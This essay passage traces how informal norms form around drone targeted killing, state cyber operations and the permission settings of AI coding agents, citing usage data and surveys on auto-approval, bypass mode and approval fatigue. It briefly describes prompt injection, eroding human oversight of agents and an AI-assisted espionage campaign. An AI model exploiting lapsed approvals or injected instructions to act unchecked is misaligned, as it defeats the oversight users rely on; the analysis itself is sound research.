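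### Did targeted killing become a norm?

Kerstin Fisk and Jennifer Ramos call preventive self-defence "a cascading norm", meaning one that states adopt in quick succession, in the subtitle of *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2014). This strong claim concerns the legal justification for striking before an attack, a broader subject than targeted killing.

The justification depends on the meaning of "imminent". The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but the traditional test requires a threat so immediate that it leaves no time for deliberation. A continuing, imminent threat is a much looser standard. Under the 2022 memorandum, a name could stay approved until the next annual review, but someone who remains a lawful target for a year is not an immediate threat in the traditional sense.

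Schmidt and Trenta (2018), in *Changes in the Law of Self-Defence*, argue that the Obama administration deliberately redefined imminence, and that the interpretation of the law changed without any change to its text. They examined four American allies (Australia, Britain, France and Israel) and four other powers (Brazil, China, India and Russia). Several, including China, India and Britain, had largely followed the American reading. Currier (2023), in *After Action*, likewise attributes an expansion of self-defence to drone use and careful legal argument. The United States had sought that expansion without much success before the 2000s.

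Britain also copied the practice, carrying out a targeted killing in Syria in 2015. *New Technologies and Legal Justification* examines how Britain defended the operation as preventive self-defence. The United States has since stretched the argument further. Since September 2025 it has struck alleged drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, and the White House also describes these strikes as self-defence.

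Jose (2017), in *Not completely the new normal*, argues more cautiously that targeted killing began to emerge as a norm after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, but had not become one. Earlier, the United States had denied such killings, refused to comment on them, or allowed other governments to claim responsibility. Under pressure from groups such as Human Rights Watch, officials started to defend the practice in public. Bin Laden's death then won over some critics, and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said that justice had been done.

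This sequence doesn't fit the theory that practice quietly creates norms. Drone strikes went on for years, but acceptance grew only after US officials had argued for them and commandos had killed Osama bin Laden, whom almost nobody wished to defend. That raid did more than any other event to strengthen the supposed drone norm, although it was not a drone strike.

According to Jose, Human Rights Watch also changed its aims, first trying to stop the norm from forming and later trying to limit it by demanding openness, investigations and an end to the CIA's role. In 2016 the Obama administration published totals for civilian deaths and ordered future administrations to do so annually. Jose counts this as a partial success for the campaigners, but it could equally be a sign of growing acceptance, since people who argue about how to conduct a practice have partly stopped arguing about whether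 to allow it.

Bode considers the matter unsettled. She lists only eight states that appear to practise targeted killing regularly, and the United States and Israel do most of it. Many other governments have said nothing, which she interprets as uncertainty rather than consent. She also doubts that the United States and Israel would accept the same conduct from everyone. Human Rights Watch raised the same point in 2012 when it asked whether China could lawfully strike a Uighur activist in New York after calling him a terrorist. If Washington would object, it is claiming a permission for itself more than a standard for all states.

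The spread of armed drones doesn't settle the dispute either. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* observes that powerful states were the main users until recently. Drones now appear in wars from Gaza to Ukraine, but using them against enemy soldiers at the front is conventional warfare, and an army can do that without accepting the killing of selected suspects in countries where it is not at war.

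If a practice counts as a norm when departures from it need a justification, the wider reading of self-defence has a fair claim to be an emerging norm, and targeted killing has a weaker one. The 2013, 2017 and 2022 rules all make capture the preferred option and require officials to justify killing instead. Secrecy also weakens targeted killing's claim. In February 2026, *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discussed reports of new American drone strikes that officials denied. Governments hide lawful operations for many reasons, but a state confident that others approved of its strikes would be less likely to deny them.

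### When the drone does the searching

A loitering munition is a drone that carries its own warhead. It circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives and explodes. Officials can approve a Predator strike on a particular person, but when a loitering munition is in an autonomous mode, a commander approves an area, a period and a type of target, and the software picks the object to hit.

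The Israeli-made Harop can work this way against radars. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, an excerpt from a book on remote warfare, cites a reported 2016 strike in Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used a Harop to hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers, killing seven. The case shows that armies have used such weapons in combat, but an operator probably chose this target, because a bus has no air defence radar for the munition to home in on.

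The same weapon can therefore be autonomous on one flight and remotely controlled on the next, so it is hard to regulate by type. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) found that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushed to add AI to its arsenal.

In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged a narrower kind of autonomy. By 2025 both armies were fitting some small attack drones with software that tracks a target after the operator selects it, so the drone can finish its approach if the radio link fails. A person still picks the target but may be unable to call off the attack. Bode and Huelss had expected vulnerable communication links to push armies in this direction.

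Autonomy can also enter the targeting process before anyone launches a weapon. The US Air Force gathers drone footage and other sensor data in a network that needs many analysts, and Bode expects AI to take over more of the sorting. If software selects which patterns reach the officials who approve a strike, requiring many of them to sign off may add little oversight, because they all rely on the same analysis.

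Haas and Fischer warned in 2017 that autonomous aircraft could extend targeted killing from counterterrorism to conflicts between states. They thought international regulation was unlikely to prevent this, and that commanders' insistence on central control might limit it but not stop it. Two of the three later changes to the American rules moved control away from the centre, which gives some reason to doubt even that safeguard.

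### A few governments and millions of users

The approval rules for drones are a useful precedent for permission modes, but drone strikes were far less frequent than an agent's requests. Even in 2010 the CIA struck in Pakistan only about once every three days, which left officials time to read a file and argue about it. A coding agent can ask for several approvals in a minute, and the approval fatigue this can cause has no close equivalent in the drone programme.

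Another difference is that the American government both carried out the strikes and wrote the rules for them, so one election could change the practice and the policy together. An AI company sets the default, but its users decide whether to keep it. If the company tightens a setting, users can loosen it again or move to a competitor.

Outsiders could also see much less of the drone programme. The Obama administration published a summary of its guidance in 2013, but released the full text, with redactions, only in August 2016, when a lawsuit threatened to force its release. Trump's 2017 rules set how certain officials must be that a target is present, but that standard is still secret. By contrast, anyone can look up which permission mode Claude Code starts in, though only Anthropic knows how many users keep that default.

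## Cyber operations: state conduct alongside agreed norms, 2007 to 2026

In 2015 experts from 20 countries agreed on a list of norms for cyber operations, so we can compare what states have done since with what their experts accepted. A cyber operation is an action that a state, or someone working for it, takes through computer networks to steal information, spread propaganda or disrupt a service. Such operations were common well before 2015. Waves of politically motivated attacks hit Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Chinese hackers also stole designs for an American fighter jet in 2007.

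### Eleven voluntary norms

China, Russia, Britain and the United States all had experts in the group, which adopted the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) by consensus. In plain language, its eleven norms say that states should:

1. cooperate to make computer networks more stable and secure
2. consider the whole context of an incident, including how hard it is to know who was responsible
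3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts
4. share information and help one another prosecute terrorists and criminals
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression
6. not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of their obligations under international law
7. protect their own critical infrastructure
8. respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack
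9. take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools
10. encourage people to report software vulnerabilities, and share the remedies
11. not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

The General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on states to be guided by it, according to *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The UN calls the items norms, but they are voluntary formal rules. Whether they are also norms in the ordinary sense depends on what states expect of one another.

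The sixth norm covers attacks on infrastructure only when they already break international law. According to the United Nations report, the norms are not meant to limit action that is otherwise lawful. A government that believes an operation is lawful can therefore believe that the norm permits it too. None of the eleven norms mentions spying by one government on another.

In December 2015, five months after the report came out, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. One violation doesn't prove that a norm is missing, since people often break norms. Russia denied responsibility rather than arguing that states may switch off each other's power in peacetime. This is only weak evidence that it knew others would condemn the conduct, because a state that only wanted to avoid sanctions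 would also have denied it.

The process continued after the next group of experts failed to reach consensus in 2017, although many observers declared it dead at the time. In December 2018 the General Assembly asked for a further group, which started from the earlier consensus reports, according to the United Nations. UNIDIR still counts the eleven norms among the main achievements of the talks.

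### A rule book on the shelf

After the attack on Estonia, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn hosted a project in which legal experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations (Jensen, 2018, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*). The first Tallinn Manual appeared in 2013 and a broader second edition in 2017. The manual has no official force, because the experts spoke only for themselves.

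In 2018 the legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined whether states were using the Tallinn Manual. They studied eleven cyber operations that took place after its first edition, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 American election. They could not tell whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and found that states varied in how much they wanted the law to be clear. They titled their paper "A Rule Book on the Shelf?" because governments seldom used the manual's detailed rules when an attack came. They thought states might use it more often as they needed to coordinate their responses.

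*War Without Words*, a reply to an article by Efrony and Shany, reports their view that states' habit of meeting cyber operations with "silence and ambiguity" held back the growth of law. Victims sometimes spoke publicly about the facts. The United States blamed North Korea for the Sony attack and imposed sanctions, but Barack Obama called the attack cyber-vandalism, which is not a category in international law. After the 2016 election he expelled 35 Russian officials and accused Russia of violating international norms, again without naming a legal rule. These responses are evidence that the American government considered the conduct wrong, but much weaker evidence that it considered the conduct illegal or would give up doing something similar itself.

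### Why secret conduct makes little law

Practice can create binding law between states even if nobody writes a treaty. Customary international law requires two things:

- **General practice.** Many states, including those the matter particularly affects, behave in a consistent way.
- **Acceptance as law.** They behave that way because they believe the law requires or permits it. Governments greet visiting presidents with a red carpet, but this is only a courtesy, since nobody believes that the law demands one.

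Cyber operations are poor evidence on both counts. Outsiders see only the operations that someone discovers and reports, so they can't tell how general a practice is. States also tend to deny their operations, and when they do, they don't explain why they had a right to carry them out. Georgieva (2020), in *The unexpected norm-setters*, notes that lawyers widely consider secret practice irrelevant to the growth of legal rules, because custom develops as states make claims in public and others respond.

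Victims' silence is just as hard to interpret. A state's failure to object can count as acceptance only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The victim of a cyber operation may not know it happened, may keep quiet to protect the source that revealed it, or may be running a similar operation and not want to condemn the method. Only the last reason comes close to acceptance, and even then the government may simply find the practice useful.

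A de facto norm requires no belief about law, but secrecy makes it hard to establish too, unless somebody leaks the documents.

### What the spies took for granted

Between 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. One of them, Territorial Dispute, checked whether other hackers were already on a computer that the NSA had entered. It looked for 45 known threats. Researchers in Budapest matched 23 of these to samples in their own collection, several of which were the work of other governments. The tool came with instructions for NSA operators to try to learn more, ask a supervisor or withdraw at once, depending on what they found.

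Georgieva argues that these instructions reveal a norm of cyber espionage. She relies on a 2016 analysis by Martha Finnemore, one of the two scholars behind the norm life cycle, and the lawyer Duncan Hollis, who divide a norm into four parts: a group with a certain identity, a behaviour prescribed for that group, a reason for considering the behaviour proper, and expectations that the group shares. In Georgieva's case, the group is the intelligence agencies, and the behaviour is entering foreign networks while avoiding confrontation with other spies. The agencies consider this proper because of their professional culture. The NSA's routine instructions suggest that it expected to meet foreign agencies and expected them to act much as it did.

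Finnemore and Hollis's account also helps explain why the UN list has had limited effect. The list describes behaviour in some detail, but the states behind it share little common identity. Two of them, China and Russia, were then also promoting a separate code of conduct with four Central Asian states, and they disagreed with Western governments about the free flow of information and how the laws of war apply. Finnemore and Hollis regard a norm as a continuing process in which a group works out, by interacting, what it expects of its members. On that view, the experts' agreement in 2015 was a step in the process and could not have completed it.

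Georgieva's case for shared expectations is weaker than her case for a regular practice. All the documents come from one agency, the NSA. She reasons that without a norm the operators would not have needed guidelines for such encounters, but an agency that only wanted to avoid detection would have written much the same guidelines. The instructions do establish that the NSA treated the presence of foreign spies as normal and had decided in advance when an operator must stop and ask.

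Other evidence supports at least part of her conclusion. *Cyber Red Flags*, from the European think tank interface, cites the view that states implicitly, if grudgingly, accept espionage for national security. That acceptance is much older than computers, so agencies may have carried an existing norm into a new medium. Broeders, in *Cyber Intelligence and International Security*, points out that many of the agencies' operations are sabotage, subversion and the manipulation of information rather than classic espionage. If agencies extend the old tolerance for spying to these activities, their practice is changing the norm without any decision at the UN.

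### Limits that nobody negotiated

A bolder theory holds that rival states have worked out limits by operating against each other. Michael Fischerkeller, of a research institute that serves the Pentagon, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist who had been scholar-in-residence at US Cyber Command, call the result "agreed competition". They adapted the idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who had noticed that enemies in a limited war may both observe restrictions that neither has proposed and that they may understand differently.

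Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, reason as follows:

1. Computer networks connect everyone, so rivals are in constant contact. On land, borders keep armies apart most of the time.
2. A state can weaken a rival through many small operations whose effects add up, such as the theft of weapon designs or industrial secrets.
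3. An operation as destructive as an armed attack would be self-defeating. The victim could lawfully respond with bombs and missiles, and a long war would cost more than it gained.
4. States therefore keep operating but stay below that ceiling. As each sees what the others do and tolerate, expectations form.

Industry reports counted 24 hacking groups, thought to be directed by governments, that attacked aerospace and defence firms between 2014 and 2016, and 25 that attacked construction and engineering firms. Studies of cyber disputes have found that very few escalated into armed conflict. These findings fit the theory, but they show only that states operate often and hold back from war, whereas the theory holds that this restraint is mutual and understood.

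In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019), Fischerkeller and Harknett think states have tacitly accepted the ceiling but are still working out which conduct below it is acceptable. They deny that the United States has agreed to Chinese theft of intellectual property or Russian interference in elections. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018), Fischerkeller warns that states could have different views of what is acceptable.

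James Miller, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Neal Pollard think the concession undermines the theory of agreed competition. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), they argue that the conduct is neither agreed nor a competition. The United States had called the thefts and the election interference unacceptable, and had charged Chinese, Russian and Iranian suspects with crimes. Describing these acts as moves in an agreed game would make them harder to condemn. Miller and Pollard add that states don't confine their disputes to computer networks, since the usual American responses include sanctions and indictments. Explicit agreement doesn't guarantee restraint either. China's president, Xi Jinping, promised to stop the theft of commercial secrets, but Miller and Pollard found it continuing years later.

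This is a strong objection to any claim that states accept everything below the ceiling.

Miller and Pollard still recognize a narrower apparent understanding that hacking to gather intelligence, or to prepare for a possible future attack, does not justify escalation. This is close to the norm that Georgieva found. The ceiling may owe little to state practice. Fischerkeller and Harknett define it by the armed attack that triggers the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, a 1945 treaty, so the limit that states are supposed to have discovered by interacting with each other was already in law.

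### Who may approve an operation

The American government also has internal rules about who must approve a cyber operation, and these are the closest parallel to an AI agent's permission settings. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Obama signed in October 2012, required the president's specific approval for operations reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as loss of life, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Officials from several departments reviewed proposals first, and the directive made an exception for emergencies. It was secret until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it in 2013.

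In August 2018 Donald Trump replaced the 2012 directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memorandum is classified, but the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that it allows the president to delegate well-defined authority to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Under the 2012 directive, a commander planning a serious operation had to wait for the president's approval, as a coding agent waits at a permission prompt. The 2018 memorandum works more like an allow rule, as Trump's 2017 rules for drone strikes did.

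The parallel is closer than the one with approval rules for drone strikes, because delay does similar harm. Cyber Command's 2018 strategy, which Fischerkeller and Harknett summarize, stresses that targets keep changing and that no capability stays effective indefinitely. An opening may close before several departments finish reviewing an operation.

American conduct appears to have changed soon afterwards. Mačák's *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand* cites a New York Times report from late 2018 that Cyber Command had targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in that year's congressional elections. Miller and Pollard discuss press reports that Cyber Command also disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread propaganda on social media. The disruption of the agency is imperfect evidence for the effect of delegation, since Trump later said he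 had authorised it himself.

If the memorandum did loosen American practice, a formal decision came before the change in conduct. This counts against the simple claim that practice sets the accepted level of autonomy and rules follow. Keeping the decision secret didn't alter the order of events, but it prevented other governments and the public from debating the change before it took effect.

Rivals' conduct helped persuade the American government to loosen its rules, and the looser rules then allowed more American operations. Cyber Command published its strategy before Trump signed the memorandum, and based it on eight years of watching adversaries operate continuously against the United States.

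Approving an operation also does not determine how much of it a person must carry out. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyber capabilities.

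## Agents that asked before acting, and how users loosened the settings, 2023 to mid-2026

The permission settings of AI agents are public, unlike many of the approval rules for drone strikes and cyber operations, and some companies have begun to release figures on how people use the settings. The first popular agents asked for approval often, and many users loosened the settings. Claude Code users did so for months before Anthropic changed its default.

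### The first defaults

Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released as open-source software in March 2023, was among the first AI agents that many people tried. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to divide a goal into steps, and before each step it displayed the command it had chosen and waited for the user to type "y". The user could also approve a number of steps in advance, or start the program in a continuous mode that did not ask for approval. The project's instructions advised against continuous mode because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

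Companies that released commercial agents in 2025 differed on which actions needed the user's approval. OpenAI's Operator, released in January, used a web browser on OpenAI's servers. It clicked and typed without asking, but it asked for confirmation before actions such as placing an order or sending an email, and it handed control back to the user for passwords and card details. On sensitive sites, such as webmail, the user had to keep watching. ChatGPT agent replaced Operator that summer and also asked before consequential steps.

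Makers of coding agents instead used the type of action to decide when the agent had to ask. Claude Code, which appeared in February 2025, asked before doing anything except reading, as it still does in Manual mode. The command-line version of Codex followed in April with three approval modes. Suggest, the default, asked before every edit and command. Auto Edit asked only before commands, and Full Auto allowed both without asking, inside a sandbox with no network access. The agent built into the code editor Cursor edited files directly and let the user accept or reject the changes afterwards, but it asked before running a command. A setting first named "YOLO mode", and later auto-run, let it run commands without asking.

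These designs produced very different numbers of questions. Operator could open dozens of pages before asking the user anything at checkout, while Claude Code might ask about one command after another during a simple clean-up. Users of coding agents therefore had much more to gain by switching the questions off. Nearly all the evidence on what users did comes from coding agents.

Codex is also an early example of a company loosening its own default. Its standard preset now lets the agent make edits and run commands inside the project without asking. Without usage figures from before the change, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was responding to users who had already loosened the setting or encouraging them to work that way.

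### No common level at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It graded each on a five-level scale that Feng helped devise, from the user as operator (level 1) to the user as observer (level 5).

| Type of agent | Number | Usual levels | What needs the user's approval |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Chat assistants with tools, including command-line agents | 12 | 1 to 3 | File edits and commands in the command-line agents; sensitive steps such as checkout in ChatGPT agent |
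| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Mostly just high-risk steps such as logging in and paying |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once deployed | Whatever the customer's staff choose when they build the agent |

Browser agents also differed from one another. Perplexity's Comet had no approval gates like those ChatGPT agent had at checkout. Users of Comet and a similar agent from the company Browser Use could not easily step in before a task was finished.

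In HubSpot's agent builder, a business agent's autonomy level can rise between design and deployment. Staff fill in a template, and by default the agent's actions need approval. But staff can also set an agent to start automatically, for instance whenever a customer record changes, and it can then work in the background without approval, at level 5.

The levels in the table are rough. ChatGPT agent ranged from level 2 to level 4, and Perplexity's search assistant was at level 2 in ordinary use and level 5 in its deep research mode. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The sample also leans towards more autonomous products, because it excludes agents that can only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and any agent below level 2.

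The AI Agent Index website says autonomy levels are rising along with the number of releases. A single snapshot can't show a trend, and the 2024 edition is a poor baseline because the researchers have since changed their selection criteria and kept only nine fields the same.

This is mostly evidence against the claim that defaults set a norm, because at the end of 2025 the accepted level of autonomy seemed to depend on the type of product. Claude Code and Comet, for example, took nearly opposite approaches to when an agent should ask. At most, there were conventions within a type of product, such as command-line agents asking before they edited files or ran commands.

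### Less approval, more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code after encountering its default settings. Among users who had signed up since mid-September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, with no manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Users also interrupted Claude more as they gained experience. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets stopped.

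The increase in auto-approval may not be entirely due to users changing their minds. Someone who signed up in mid-September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared, so the far end of the curve represents very heavy users, some of whom may always have preferred an agent that didn't ask. If a fifth of new users' sessions already ran without manual approval, long experience with Claude Code can't explain those sessions, although some of the users had presumably tried other agents.

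Anthropic adds that the default probably affected the results. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so people who wanted more autonomy had to loosen the settings.

The study also found that the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds while the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, but if better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This supports the view that the level of autonomy is a choice, though turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model can do more unsupervised work in less time.

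Anthropic also told policymakers that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should instead focus on whether someone is in a position to monitor and intervene. The company, which sells agents, was citing its customers' habits as a reason not to write its own default into law. It changed that default six months later.

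### Allow rules and bypass mode by mid-2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Most of the rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), such as Python. One line of Python can delete a folder, so a user who allows Python has in practice approved deletion too, even though the rule may look safer than one for `rm`. If both figures are shares of all command-line users, as Anthropic appears to present them, almost everyone who had written a rule had given up most of the protection that prompts offered.

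About 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Not all of these users were necessarily careless, since the figures don't separate sessions in containers, where Anthropic recommends bypass mode, from sessions on ordinary laptops.

Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved permission requests at about the same rate as Claude Code's users but bypassed them less often. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that over one week of command-line sessions, Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls and users approved 97.1% of the requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with all tools trusted, its version of bypass mode, which is about half of Claude Code's share.

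A 97% approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of it. When Amazon's employees tried out an AI reviewer for Kiro in the autumn, the model settled roughly 97% of the actions it reviewed without asking anyone, blocking under 1%. It therefore approved actions at about the same rate as people had, and boredom is not a plausible explanation for the model's rate. The comparison is loose, since the employees' work may differ from that of Kiro's other users, but it does mean that we can't learn much from the approval rate without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal.

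Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' response to plans, in which Claude sets out how it intends to do a task. Users rejected 39% of plans, so they were evidently willing to refuse when they had an opinion. But rejecting a plan may only be a way to ask for changes, and a request to run the tests leaves little to change.

Both companies published their approval rates while introducing automatic review, so they had a reason to emphasize how badly approval prompts worked. The settings data are harder to dismiss because they show that large numbers of people chose to leave manual approval while it was still Claude Code's default. This is good evidence for the rival explanation that users loosened the settings first and the company followed.

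The default still mattered. Three-quarters of sessions did not start in bypass mode, and about half of command-line users had no shell allow rule of their own.

### What developers say they do

Usage logs record what people clicked but not why. Two surveys from the autumn of 2026 asked them.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then used the interviews to write a survey that 115 people completed. They put the questions about permissions only to the 107 respondents who had noticed an agent ask for permission.

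Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

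More than three-quarters of these developers said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 23.4% said they would never let one delete files. A sizeable minority (22.4%) refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time, so even if a norm of letting agents run freely was forming, not all of these developers shared it.

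Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and many that people had filled in too quickly. Most respondents lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code.

Their main finding is that developers who carefully check an agent's code don't always check its actions as carefully. About half of the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because the finished code may contain no trace of an agent opening a file of passwords or deleting something outside the project. The share who often approved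 an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. The team had planned to use the five-level scale, but pilot participants found it slow and difficult, so the team switched to a simple rating from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings and differences between activities for only 2.1%, leaving about 70% that neither explained.

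Within every activity, developers' ratings covered the whole scale, which counts against a settled norm. If developers shared an understanding of how much an agent should do unasked in security work, for example, their ratings for that activity should have clustered. Individual temperament or workplace seems to matter more than any common standard.

Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports, which is a particular problem when the subject is attention. Answering a separate question from Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than had said they read the requests carefully.

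### Trust, fatigue or normalization

There are at least three ways to read this evidence. Anthropic thinks experienced users have come to trust the agent, so instead of approving each action they watch Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together. Usage by Anthropic's own staff offers some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which gave employees who noticed it a good reason to intervene less, and the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

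A less flattering explanation is approval fatigue, in which users tire of the prompts and eventually look for a way to stop them. Salerno and colleagues conclude from this that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference. When a tired user picks "don't ask again", one careless answer becomes a standing rule that later looks like a deliberate decision. Fatigue also complicates the idea that users led the move to looser settings. If constant prompts drove people to bypass mode, the ask-first default helped produce the behaviour that later justified replacing it.

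The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the third idea, normalization of deviance, to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers made repairs, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, Vaughan found much the same history behind the foam debris that had struck it.

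Nobody at NASA was ignoring the problem. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes engineers who examined the damage each time and found a reason to continue:

- **Mixed signals.** A flight with little or no damage often followed a flight with some, so engineers believed they had fixed the fault.
- **Weak signals.** Some damage was worse than the accepted range, but it happened in circumstances so unusual that they did not expect a repeat.
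- **Routine signals.** Damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

Pressure to keep to the launch schedule discouraged long investigations of faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials depended on the project teams for information, so their formal reviews confirmed what the teams had already decided.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in something the model reads (prompt injection). Companies still let model output trigger consequential actions. Because nothing bad happens most of the time, they relax or drop human oversight and come to confuse "the absence of a successful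 attack with the presence of robust security". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had long wondered whether anyone would take the danger seriously before it caused a loss that made headlines.

The analogy fits companies better than individual users. Vaughan's concept requires an organisation to depart from its own safety standard, as NASA did. A freelance programmer who turns on bypass mode departs from Anthropic's advice, but she may never have adopted that advice as her own standard. An employer that has a policy of human approval and lets it lapse is a much closer match.

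### A story about banks

The best-known example of such a lapse comes from finance. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) states that firms deployed agents as decision support, then gradually relaxed the confirmation requirements and raised the autonomy thresholds. An agent could end up with the powers of a high-risk system under controls written for a cautious pilot. The paper calls this kind of creep one of the dominant failure modes in practice.

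The later paper's only source for the story is Rhea Saxena's article *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*. Saxena works at the Responsible AI Institute, and her article refers to "conversations with banks and payment networks over the past year". It names no firm, gives no figures and cites no documents, and it recommends the institute's own tool for classifying agents by risk. She may well be describing something that happened, but the later paper makes one person's summary of private conversations read like an established pattern.

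The article's claim that "No one made the decision at all" also goes beyond its own account. In that account, people relaxed the confirmations because the system had been reliable, raised the thresholds because there was a business case, and approved a new use that needed new connections. But nobody looked at the combined changes and decided whether the original approval still covered them. This is close to what Vaughan describes, and it is a plausible danger for any company that changes its settings one at a time, but the article is very thin evidence that it has happened widely in finance.

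### Evidence that separates the readings

Fatigue has the most direct support. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The session lasted a few hours at most, so trust built up over months can't explain the decline. The testers might have decided within the session that the agent was reliable, and they had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but such a steep and rapid decline looks much more like tiredness or boredom than a considered change in supervision.

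The interruption figures are weaker evidence for the trust interpretation than they first appear. A user on manual approval can stop a bad action by refusing it, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt, so some of the rise probably comes from users interrupting actions they would previously have refused. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

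The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic lists five common reasons, and none is that Claude was about to do something dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users do monitor agents, but mostly for the quality of the work, so a user who is alert to a clumsy solution can still miss a command that exposes a password.

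Wu and colleagues made 110 comparisons and found none in which developers who gave their agents more autonomy also used more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who granted more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. The correlations were weak to moderate, and watching an agent at work is not quite the same as using a safeguard, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers were replacing approval with better supervision.

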